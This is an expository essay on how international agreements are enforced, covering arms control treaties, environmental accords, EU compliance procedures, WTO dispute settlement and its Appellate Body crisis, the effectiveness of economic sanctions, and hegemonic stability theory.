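The nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s are among their main examples of shallow cooperation. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had under construction. Both could add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers and bombers. But it also let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70%. The limits closely matched what both sides already planned, so compliance with them is weak evidence of whether rivals will accept real restraint without enforcement.

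Later arms treaties are harder for the enforcement school to explain. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and the first START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%, according to Downs and colleagues, who count both among deep agreements with no enforcement provisions. They add that the cuts may look deeper than they were because they are measured against the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. This explanation fits START, signed in 1991, better than the INF Treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up. A better defence of the enforcement school may be that either side could have resumed building missiles if the other cheated.

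Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changes in prices, domestic political transitions and new ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still defend enforcement as a policy because governments know more about how to use it than about how to change prices or ideas.

### Why rare punishment proves little

The small number of sanctions could mean that enforcement is irrelevant or that it is highly effective, because states never have to carry out a threat that works. Downs concludes that counting sanctions cannot show which is true. Counting disputes that end in negotiation cannot show this either, since the parties may settle, as in plea bargaining, because they know what will happen if they don't.

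He also doubts that violations stemming from vague texts or weak administration are as unintentional as the managerial school believes. Negotiators sometimes leave a passage vague because they could not agree, and a government can later use the vagueness to excuse a violation. Administrative capacity depends partly on how much a government chooses to spend on it. If violators receive money to help them comply, other states may conclude that compliance is not urgent.

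The two theories make different predictions about what happens when parties try to clarify an ambiguous agreement. If the ambiguity is an accident, the parties should be glad to clear it up and usually manage it without much trouble. If it hides an unresolved conflict, clarifying the text will reopen that conflict. Downs expects the latter, although he does not count how often each happens.

Some violations are clearly deliberate. Eleven international fisheries commissions set ambitious catch limits with weak enforcement, and member states often ignored the limits. According to Downs and colleagues, the worst offenders were often rich states that could have monitored their own fleets but saw little reason to restrain their fishermen when other countries would probably not do the same. Compliance improved after coastal states gained control of waters up to 200 miles from shore, where enforcement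 was much easier.

Both schools cite oil tankers, which used to discharge oily ballast water at sea, as evidence for their view. From 1954 an international shipping body limited how much oil a ship could release on a voyage, but nobody could easily check what a captain did far from land. In 1978 its successor required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance came close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations both easier to see and easier to punish, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

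### The test on fifty environmental agreements

Because so little can be learned from the number of punishments, Downs looks at what states write into their treaties. If states believe that deep cooperation needs enforcement, their deeper agreements should contain stronger enforcement provisions. He and two colleagues tested this on the fifty environmental agreements already described, only ten of which had clear enforcement provisions. All fifty were in force, listed in a United Nations register, and signed by the United States.

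The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and depth. For depth, they estimated how far members' behaviour had changed between the signing of the agreement and the latest published accounts of its effects. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance if the scores were unrelated.

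The result is limited evidence about causes. Downs himself calls the depth scores crude and the data a small first step. They come from an unpublished 1997 conference paper and cover only environmental agreements that the United States had signed. States have more to fear from a secret missile programme than from a neighbour's sulphur emissions, so the result may not carry over to arms control.

The researchers' measure of depth is a bigger problem. They compared behaviour with the situation at signing, so they counted any later change as an effect of the agreement, even if cheaper technology caused it. They also measured what states did, whereas the 1996 paper defines depth by what a treaty requires, so a treaty that demanded a great deal and failed would score as shallow. The correlation could mean that states add enforcement provisions to ambitious treaties, that enforcement makes treaties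 work, or that problems governments take seriously lead to both stronger provisions and greater change.

A better test would compare otherwise similar deep agreements with and without enforcement provisions. Downs explains that this is difficult because states usually attach such provisions to deep agreements, leaving few without them to compare. The study is good evidence that states act as if enforcement mattered for deep environmental cooperation, but it does not show whether they are right.

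### Selection into treaties

States choose what to put in treaties and which ones to join. Suppose ten of twenty states have already decided to stop testing a weapon, and only those ten ratify a ban. A researcher who compares the two groups will find perfect compliance among members and continued testing among the rest, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

Downs and the managerial school both face this problem, and Simmons finds it in almost every study of how treaties affect behaviour. Researchers, including Simmons and Jana von Stein, have developed statistical corrections, but Simmons describes them as highly imperfect. The bias can also go the other way, because comparing members with non-members will understate a treaty's effect if states outside it adopt its standards.

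A treaty can be useful even if it only reveals which states already intend to comply. Ratification often requires a difficult vote in parliament, and a government that plans to cheat has less reason to go through one. Lisa Martin, whose work Simmons surveys, found that American presidents typically use treaties, which need the Senate's consent, for high-value commitments and simpler executive agreements for others. Choosing a treaty reassures partners about a government's present intentions but does little to hold the government to the agreement if its interests change later, which is when the consequences of a violation matter.

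### Reputation as a reason to comply

Part of what a violator loses may be its good reputation, which it may need for the next agreement. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that a state that signs a treaty pledges its whole reputation for keeping promises. As Simmons points out, this works only if other states think breaking a treaty is worse than breaking an ordinary political promise.

There is some evidence that people care whether policies comply with international law. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz, respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. Simmons considers this plausible evidence of how reputation works, but warns that survey opinions do not easily turn into pressure at elections.

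Reputation has several limits as a substitute for punishment. Like retaliation, it works only if others detect the violation and the violator cares about the future. A state that violates an agreement in one area may not lose its reputation in unrelated areas. A government may also want different reputations with different audiences. In trade, for example, it may want foreigners to see it as cooperative and voters to see it as a defender of local industry. Other states may also keep dealing with a violator because each profits from doing so, which weakens the penalty.

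### How the European Union combines help and penalties

Tallberg argues that assistance and punishment work best together. His main evidence comes from the European Union (EU), which can apply both to the same violation. The EU gives poorer regions money to adjust, allows new members extra time, and publishes guidance on unclear rules. If the European Commission, the EU's executive body, still suspects a violation, it first talks to the government informally, which clears up many misunderstandings. It then sends a formal notice and then a detailed legal opinion, after which it can take the government to the European Court of Justice.

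Most disputes end before they reach the court. The figures below cover the twelve states that were members before 1995.

| Stage of the procedure, 1978–2000 | Cases | Share of formal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | 15,577 | 100% |
| Detailed legal opinion | 5,900 | 38% |
| Referral to the court | 1,737 | 11% |

Since 1993 the court has also been able to fine a state that ignores its judgment. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, of up to 264,000 euros a day, and the court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete. Tallberg interprets this as successful deterrence. But the court could not impose fines for most of the period in the table, so negotiation, public criticism and the prospect of losing in court must explain much of the compliance.

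The EU also makes it easier to compare causes of violations, because members have to follow the same rules whether or not each would have chosen them. EU rules on air pollution copied the German approach, so Germany had little to change, while Spain faced high costs and refused to implement them. That fits the enforcement school's view that states violate rules when compliance is expensive. Finland's experience fits the managerial view. The legislative powers of its self-governing Åland Islands delayed Finnish implementation of EU rules and led to 290 proceedings in 1996. After Finland found a way to deal with the problem, the number fell to 44 in 1999.

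These results suggest that a good compliance system needs a way to tell whether a state is unwilling or unable to comply. Fining a government that cannot comply does little good, and sending money to one that refuses to comply may reward the refusal. The EU can tell these cases apart because the Commission and the court are independent of the member governments. Citizens and companies can also sue in national courts, whose rulings governments find hard to ignore. Rival states usually share no such institutions, and Tallberg considers compliance systems less effective when the parties supervise one another.

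### Whether strict enforcement keeps states out

Transformationalists fear that penalties drive states away, so they recommend starting with soft obligations that nearly every state can accept and relying on discussion to make members more ambitious over time.

Most of the evidence that penalties themselves deter states from joining agreements is indirect. Fewer than half of the UN's members have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, which suggests that many governments avoid binding judgments when they can. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq refused to join the 1997 treaty banning landmines, but they may have objected to giving up the weapon more than to any penalty for keeping it.

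Downs used the same set of environmental agreements to study change over time. Fourteen had begun as transformationalists recommend, while seven had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others later. The median strict agreement was 53% deeper on his crude scale than the median soft one, and the difference remained after he controlled for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership of the strict agreements grew by an average of 308%.

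That growth is evidence against the claim that strict enforcement always deters states from joining, but seven agreements are a small sample, and a small agreement can grow by a large percentage with few new members. An agreement that goes from six members to twenty-four, for example, has grown by 300%. States that joined later may also have done so because compliance had become easier, in which case they had little reason to fear the penalties.

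Starting small also requires that the first members benefit even while other states stay outside. A ban on landmines can help countries where mines injure people, even if some major military powers do not sign. Downs warns that security agreements will not always meet this condition, because one that leaves out the most reluctant states may accomplish almost nothing.

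## Who pays to punish a violator

When only two states are involved, the victim of a breach can retaliate without any extra loss to itself. Most agreements have more members, and punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too. A country that imposes trade sanctions loses exports or cheap imports, while all the members benefit if the agreement becomes more secure. Each member would rather another act, so carrying out a threat may not be worthwhile for any single member even when it is for the group.

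### Why states leave punishment to others

Suppose that punishing a treaty violator is worth 12 in total to the other members, because it discourages later violations, and that the one state that carries out the punishment gives up 3 to do so. (The numbers are invented.) If two members share the benefit equally, each receives 6, so either would gain a net 3 by acting alone, though it would gain 6 if the other acted. If twelve members share the benefit equally, each receives only 1. The group would still gain a net 9, but the state that carried out the punishment would lose a net 2.

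Downs notes that the incentive to punish falls as membership grows. He adds that some agreements produce benefits that members can't withhold from a violator, such as cleaner air. Members then have to threaten something outside the agreement, such as the violator's access to their markets. Trade is easier to use as a penalty because a country can close its market to one partner while keeping it open to the rest.

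In theory, members could also punish any state that failed to do its share of the punishing, and the folk theorem relies on such threats. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, doubts that states would carry them out. A group imposing sanctions has good reason to warn its members against leaving, but once a member has left, punishing it means starting a second costly dispute.

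### Penalties written into the treaty

Members can agree on a penalty before anyone breaks the rules. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, compares two environmental treaties whose members tried this, with much more success in one than in the other.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. It bans trade in these chemicals, and in products that contain them, between members and non-members. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to change other countries' behaviour. The threat was credible because members had their own reasons to impose the ban. Without it, factories outside the treaty could have taken over the business that members were giving up and kept damaging the ozone layer.

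Montreal had other advantages. The damage from ozone loss was large, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were in the best position to sell the new ones. Rich members also paid for poorer members to comply, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. These advantages make it hard to tell how much of the treaty's success was due to the trade ban.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. Under rules agreed in 2001, a country that emitted 100 tonnes over its limit had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett's main objection is that the violator had to impose this penalty on itself. Its limit for the next period required its own consent, so it could insist on a limit 130 tonnes higher and lose nothing. It could also miss the next target and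 carry the penalty forward again. The penalty was also not legally binding, because members had not adopted the required amendment.

Under Kyoto, the other members could impose one penalty themselves, a ban on the violator trading emission permits, but this would have hurt some of them too. Excluding a large seller would have raised the price for countries that needed permits, and excluding a large buyer would have lowered it for countries with permits to sell.

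Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were about 25% above that level, and by the time Barrett wrote, the government had given up on the target. Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and it left a year later without facing any penalty. A penalty that falls only on members does little to deter a country that is free to leave. Barrett had warned of the opposite problem, that if trade restrictions applied only to countries outside a climate treaty, a country could escape them by joining and then ignoring its limit.

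He doubts that a climate treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Almost everything takes energy to make, and two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions, so emissions would have to be calculated for each product. A blunter restriction would avoid these calculations, but penalties usually become less credible as they become more severe, and the target might respond with a trade war. Governments that expect real penalties may also insist on weaker limits, in which case stronger enforcement would make the treaty shallower.

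### Retaliation by the injured state

The WTO leaves punishment to the member that a violation has injured, which usually has the strongest motive to act. The procedure has several steps:

1. The injured member asks the other for consultations.
2. If these fail, it requests a panel to judge the case. The other side can block the first request but not the second.
3. If neither side appeals, the members adopt the panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to.
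4. The losing member gets a reasonable period in which to comply.
5. If it does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade it is losing. Arbitrators decide the amount if the two sides disagree.

In 2026, Indonesia turned to the last of these steps in a dispute with the European Union, despite the EU's formal objection, according to *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026).

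Barrett illustrates how the threat can work with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and both a panel and the appeal judges found that they broke WTO rules. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to take effect in December 2003.

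Retaliation of this kind also harms some people on the side that retaliates, although Barrett claims it harms only its target. European shoppers would have paid more for the fruit. European growers would have gained, however, so the EU had some support at home for carrying out its threat. Barrett also admits that the United States could keep its tariffs for a long time before it faced any threat of retaliation, and that delay probably made them worth imposing.

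In Downs's view, a shared formal procedure also makes judgments about violations more accurate and coordinates the punishment. If each member judged violations for itself, some would see a serious breach where others saw none, and they would disagree about how to respond. Members accept the procedure's ruling because they could otherwise face direct retaliation.

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. It has seven seats and needs at least three judges to hear a case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The United States blocked appointments until fewer than three judges were left, and all seven seats are now empty. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void". Nobody can hear the appeal, so the ruling never takes effect and the winner never gets permission to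 retaliate. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that this has happened to most panel reports.

On 24 November 2026 the United States refused for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's empty seats, although 132 members supported doing so. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records Washington's argument that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and its claim to have identified 56 examples. In April it had complained that the WTO had not addressed its fundamental concerns (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)). Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February the United States itself appealed to the empty body after losing a case about its tax credits.

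Members still use the rest of the system. They have brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working, according to *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). By September 2026, members had filed 25 appeals into the void, four of them in the previous year, while many governments had chosen not to appeal so that rulings could take effect (*Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, Mail & Guardian, 2026). Since 2020, some members, including China, Brazil and the EU, have also agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves.

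The United States does not take part in that arrangement, so it can still stop a ruling against it by appealing. At the November meeting, Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties of 25% and 12.5%, and the United States blocked the first request. If a panel is eventually set up and rules for Brazil, the United States could stop the ruling by appealing. Brazil could raise its own tariffs without permission, but it would then risk breaking WTO rules itself.

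### The veto in the Security Council

In principle, the UN Security Council can solve the problem of who should punish a violator, because it can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Such an order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These five permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement but not when it votes on enforcement.

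It can also protect its friends. In May 2022, for example, Russia and China vetoed tighter sanctions on North Korea after new missile tests.

The UN Security Council seldom ordered sanctions during the Cold War. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, counts two cases in the Council's first four decades, Rhodesia in 1966 and South Africa in 1977. Between 1990 and August 1994, the Council imposed sanctions on eight targets, including Iraq, Libya, Haiti and a rebel movement in Angola. None of the ten targets was a permanent member of the Council.

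The veto can also help enforcement if states arrange it beforehand. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block their return.

### Sanctions that end when the leader leaves

States can also reduce the cost of punishment by ending it as soon as the responsible leader loses office. The sanctions may otherwise be the same as any others, and may hurt the whole population. McGillivray and Smith quote President Clinton, who said in March 1999 that the United States had "no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia", only with their leaders. NATO's commander in Europe later suggested that Yugoslavia would not get the reconstruction aid it needed while Slobodan Milošević was president.

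Such punishments should be rare and short in democracies, but elsewhere they may last for years. McGillivray and Smith point out that Saddam Hussein stayed in power after losing the Gulf War and facing severe sanctions, while George H. W. Bush, who won the war, lost office over a slight economic slowdown.

Foreign hostility may help an autocrat. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners, and that unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents. McGillivray and Smith reply that a show of public support may only mean that a leader is working harder to keep his position. But they accept that autocrats typically stay in power and their countries stay isolated. Sanctions aimed at leaders therefore work best against governments that voters can remove, which are the least likely to need sanctioning.

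### How often economic sanctions work

The best-known count of successful economic sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. In 1990 they listed 115 cases since 1914 and judged 40 of them successful, or about 35%. The third edition of their study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases up to 2000 and repeats their earlier finding that about a third succeeded.

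Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

| Pape's judgment of the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to determine | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

Much of the gap comes from Pape's stricter definition. He asks whether economic pressure alone can make a government change its political behaviour, so he does not count sanctions as successful where force settled the dispute. He also excludes trade disputes, where he considers economic pressure useful and routine, so his figure provides little evidence about WTO retaliation. Elliott defended the original study, but Pape maintained his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

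Newer collections are much larger. The Global Sanctions Data Base, for instance, covers well over a thousand cases since 1950. But more cases do not settle the argument, because researchers still have to judge whether each target gave in and whether it did so because of the sanctions.

Neither success rate measures deterrence, because a list of imposed sanctions leaves out the threats that worked. A violator may keep what it has gained and live with the sanctions for years. David Baldwin, an expert on economic statecraft, would call that a partial success because the sanctions harm the violator. Pape objects that by this definition sanctions could never fail. Pape's standard is right for judging whether sanctions reverse a violation, but the harm matters for deterrence because another government may see it and decide that a violation isn't worth it.

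### Why coalitions fall apart

Drezner found that earlier studies showed either no link or a negative one between cooperation among countries imposing sanctions and the sanctions' success. This is surprising because a country that loses one trading partner can often find another, but has fewer alternatives if many close their markets at once.

He examined 110 cases from Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's 1990 data. In 61 of them, the country leading the sanctions received no help, and in only ten did it receive significant help. Help should in principle have made the sanctions stronger, since the countries imposing them accounted for 56% of the target's trade when cooperation was significant, compared with 18% when there was none.

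Drezner found that the evidence best fitted the explanation that coalition members promise to cooperate and later change their minds. He found little support for two other explanations. One is that countries look for allies mainly in the hardest disputes, in which the target was unlikely to give way anyway. The other is that a coalition can agree only on a rigid demand that leaves no room for compromise. In late 1990, for example, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two islands, and the coalition could not accept without abandoning the principle that had united it.

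The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union in 1980 shows how this can happen. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter restricted grain sales, and eight days later the other main exporters pledged to limit theirs. Within days, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina abandoned its pledge. Australia and then Canada increased their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

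If a target expects this to happen, it can wait. In Drezner's results, targets made significantly smaller concessions to informal coalitions than to a single country. The effect on concessions turned positive when an international organisation supported the sanctions. Organisations can pay countries that suffer from sanctions, as they did with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and can reassure each member that the others are holding firm. Governments can also point to their international obligations when businesses at home demand that trade resume.

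Smuggling seems to have mattered less. The costs to targets rose with the level of cooperation, even when no organisation was involved. If private firms had undone the sanctions, large coalitions should have hurt targets no more than small ones.

These results warrant some caution because an international organisation supported the sanctions in only 24 cases, and it may have done so mainly when its members were already determined to act. Drezner also relies on the dataset that Pape criticised. Even by his estimates, the benefit of cooperation through an organisation is smaller than the harm from informal cooperation.

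### What makes a punisher credible

In the example with twelve members, a state loses 2 by punishing the violator alone. It will do so only if the cost falls or if it gains something else by acting. More generally, let B be the total benefit of punishment, n the number of members who share it equally, c the cost to the punisher, and r the value to the punisher of its reputation for carrying out threats. A state will punish if

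B/n + r ≥ c.

Suppose punishing a violator produces a total benefit of B = 12, shared equally among n = 12 parties, and costs the punisher c = 3. The punisher's share of the benefit is only 1, so its reputation must be worth at least 2 for punishing to be worthwhile. If the cost fell to 1, its share of the benefit would be enough on its own.

The punisher's own costs therefore matter as much as the target's. Drezner found that sanctions brought significantly smaller concessions when they cost the country leading them more. A threat is most credible when the punisher would want to carry it out anyway, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban or a retaliatory tariff that domestic producers welcome. Few sanctions meet that condition. For example, a country that buys most of its gas from a rival cannot easily threaten to stop buying it.

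If members decide on the response beforehand, they don't have to negotiate it during a crisis, when the violator can offer some of them a better deal. But an advance decision is useful only if others can carry it out without the violator's consent. The Kyoto Protocol set a precise penalty in advance, and it failed because the violator had to cooperate in its own punishment.

Reputation gives a state a reason to punish a violator even when it would lose more than its share of the benefit. It matters most to states that expect to make further threats, which is one reason theorists often look to a dominant state to do the punishing. An international organisation can give smaller states a similar reason to punish. In 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions on North Korea without UN support, partly because some of its political parties had embarrassing financial links to a group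 of Korean residents in Japan. Drezner cites the view that offending the UN would have hurt Japanese politicians far more at home than offending that group.

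## What a dominant state contributes to enforcement

A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that it can uphold rules largely on its own. It has the most reason of any state to protect a reputation for punishing violators. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes hegemonic stability theory as the view that strong international regimes develop more easily when power is concentrated in one dominant state. A regime is the set of rules, bodies and shared expectations that govern one area of relations between states, such as trade. Scholars developed the theory in the 1970s, mainly from the cases of Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

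### Paying for order or imposing it

The economist Charles Kindleberger explained the Great Depression by arguing that Britain had become too weak to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to take over. He concluded that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Webb and Krasner, 1989, *Hegemonic stability theory*). Kindleberger regarded stability as a public good, meaning that all countries benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Smaller countries know that their contributions will hardly change the outcome, so they leave the job to others. A dominant state, or hegemon, is large enough to provide stability by itself. It keeps its market open during recessions, lends money in a crisis and supplies a currency that other countries can use.

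Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted this argument but put more emphasis on power. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argues that a large, advanced economy wants open trade because it gains both wealth and political influence. It gains influence because it would lose less than its partners if trade stopped. Such a state can offer other countries access to its market, withhold aid from them, or compete ruinously with them in other markets. Krasner considers military force an inefficient way to change economic policies and thinks a hegemon is unlikely to use it against medium-sized states.

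The two versions differ on whether the other states want the rules. Kindleberger assumes they do and that the only difficulty is getting someone to pay for them. Gilpin and Krasner allow that some states may object, because open trade can make a rival stronger even while it makes both richer. The hegemon then has to buy or force their consent, and it may enforce rules that mostly benefit itself.

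### When one state will pay alone

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that upholding a rule costs 30 and is worth 100 to all states together. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 40, so it can pay the whole cost and still be 10 ahead. If ten states receive 10% each, any one of them acting alone would spend 30 to gain 10. None will do so, although together they would be 70 better off if the rule were upheld.

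Coercion can make up for a smaller share of the benefits. Suppose the largest state receives only 25 out of a total benefit of 100, which is too little to justify contributing the full 30 itself. If it spends 3 on threats that make the others contribute 15, it spends 18 in total and comes out 7 ahead. The others also gain in this example, since they receive 75 and contribute 15. But the largest state could also impose a rule that left them worse off, provided the rule was worth more to it than it spent on the threats.

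Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objects that both versions assume states cannot act as a group. Suppose that three states receive 15% each. None would contribute 30 alone to gain 15, but if each contributes 10, each comes out 5 ahead. They also have some protection against cheating, because if one stopped contributing, the other two would have to contribute 30 between them to gain 30 and would have no reason to continue. The cheater would then save 10 but lose 15. A fourth state of the same size would weaken this protection, because any three could still gain by maintaining the rule and each state might hope to be the one that contributed nothing.

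Snidal also uses simple models to show that a hegemon's decline can lead to a better and fairer outcome for the group. Suppose that stricter enforcement would cost another 60 and add another 100 in benefits. A hegemon that receives 40% of the benefits will not pay the 60, because it would gain only 40. Two partners that receive 17.5% each already get 17.5 from the basic rule without paying. If each paid a third of the full cost of 90, it would get 35 in benefits but keep only 5 after paying 30, so both would refuse.

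Now suppose that the hegemon declines and the partners grow until each of the three receives 25%. None will pay by itself for even the basic rule, so they have to negotiate. Splitting the basic cost would leave each with 15, and splitting the full cost would leave each with 20, so they have reason to choose stricter enforcement than the hegemon provided.

The arithmetic leaves out the difficulty of reaching such a bargain. Each state may hold out for a smaller contribution, and each has to know whether the others have made theirs. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* suggests that several great powers can serve as a "group hegemon", but only if an institutional arrangement also shapes their behaviour.

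Critics have also questioned whether free trade is a public good, since countries can exclude rule-breakers from it, and whether a hegemon would want it. A very large buyer may gain from a tariff, because lower demand forces foreign sellers to cut their prices. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, which answers such critics, argues that a hegemon may forgo the tariff to protect its long-run reputation. Its restraint then depends on how much it values the future, as any other state's does in the repeated game.

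### Why rules may outlast the power behind them

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepts that American power was important in creating the economic regimes that followed the Second World War. He argues that these regimes can survive the decline of that power because maintaining a regime is easier than creating one.

He explains this with the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay what a good car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and deals that would have benefited both sides never happen. Similarly, governments may turn down useful agreements because they do not know which partners will keep them. A regime gives governments standards for judging one another's conduct and brings their officials into regular contact, so each knows more about what the others are likely to do.

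A regime also makes bargaining easier. Governments settle the general rules once instead of starting again with every dispute, and they have a regular place to meet. They can also trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. Setting up a regime takes a lot of work, so governments may keep one they find imperfect because replacing it would take more effort than keeping it.

These links between issues also give governments a reason to comply. Keohane imagines a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers demand protection from imports. An import quota that broke the rules might benefit the country if nothing else were at stake, but other countries could respond by keeping out its semiconductors, so the government may comply.

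Keohane thus argues that a few sizable states can do part of the enforcing that a hegemon would do if they monitor one another and make their cooperation depend on compliance. He admits that such enforcement is "neither swift nor certain" and that retaliation for specific violations is an unreliable way to maintain a regime. His argument is less useful to states that want to create a demanding regime from scratch, although he thinks the confidence built up in older regimes can make new ones easier to create.

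Realists reply that better information does not remove the fear of a partner's growing strength. Suppose an agreement would give one state a gain of 3 and its rival a gain of 6. The first state may still refuse it if the rival could turn the difference into military power. Webb and Krasner point out that the countries that cooperated most closely on trade after 1945 were members of a military alliance led by the United States. These allies had less reason to worry about one another's growth.

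The United States treated the Soviet bloc very differently, restricting exports that could strengthen the Soviet economy or military even though American companies lost business to European and Japanese competitors who faced looser controls. If Webb and Krasner are right, Keohane's regimes rested partly on American military protection, so their survival is weaker evidence about agreements between rivals.

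### Trade between the wars and after 1945

The 1930s fit Kindleberger's account fairly well. The United States raised tariffs sharply with the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. Britain raised its own in 1931 and in 1932 introduced extensive preferences for trade within its empire. Germany and Japan formed trading blocs too. Barriers fell again only after the Second World War, when the United States was both dominant and willing to lead.

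But the United States was already the world's largest economy between the wars, so if power alone determined openness, trade should have been more open. Krasner admits that his theory does not fully explain this period. It also has trouble with the years from 1900 to 1913 and those after 1960, but fits the other three periods he examined. He blames domestic politics, because earlier policies had strengthened groups that later resisted change. The United States was able to uphold open trade between the wars but was unwilling to do so. It is also hard to separate the effect of lacking a hegemon from that of the Depression, which made governments everywhere more protectionist.

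The late nineteenth century fits the coercive version poorly. Germany, France, Italy and Austria-Hungary all raised their tariffs between 1876 and 1892. Krasner lists access to a large market among a hegemon's main means of persuasion, yet Britain kept its market open to all four countries.

In the mid-1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned that American decline would make the world economy less stable and less open. Webb and Krasner later checked that prediction. In the table below, trade means exports plus imports.

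| Measure | 1950s | 1970 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of industrial countries' total output | 57.7% | 40.4% | 39.8% |
| US share of world monetary reserves | 42.4% | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| Trade relative to output, United States | 9.8% | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| Trade relative to output, West Germany | 29.4% | 40.1% | 57.5% |
| Trade relative to output, Japan | 23.2% | 20.3% | 21.6% |

American economic dominance declined until about 1970 and then mostly levelled off. Trade grew about 1.4 times as fast as output in the 1970s and 1980s, much as it had in the 1960s. Governments agreed to cut tariffs further in the late 1970s, though they relied more on other trade barriers. The share of American manufactured imports subject to these other barriers rose from 6% in 1980 to 13% in 1983. No comparable figures exist for the 1950s and 1960s, so it is unclear whether overall protection increased.

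Webb and Krasner conclude that the world economy remained too open to fit a theory in which stability requires a hegemon and the United States was no longer one. They offer several defences of the theory, including that the United States may still have been strong enough to count as a hegemon and that the effects of its decline may have been delayed. These defences are hard to test unless theorists specify in advance how much power a hegemon needs and how long the delay can last. Krasner had also never claimed that a hegemon was indispensable, because he thought many small, highly developed states could sustain open trade too.

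The effect of declining power is clearer in the oil market. Arab exporters tried to cut off supplies after the 1967 war with Israel and failed, but they succeeded after the 1973 war. The United States was still the world's largest economy, but it had since lost the spare production capacity it needed to replace the missing oil and defeat an embargo.

### How the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons

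The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. More than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. The United States did much to keep that number low, partly because it could threaten allies that depended on it.

In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the country's economic and military ties with the United States, and South Korea cancelled it. The United States also pressed Taiwan to stop similar work in the 1970s and to close a research reactor in 1988. Both governments depended on American protection, so even a threat to reduce it was serious.

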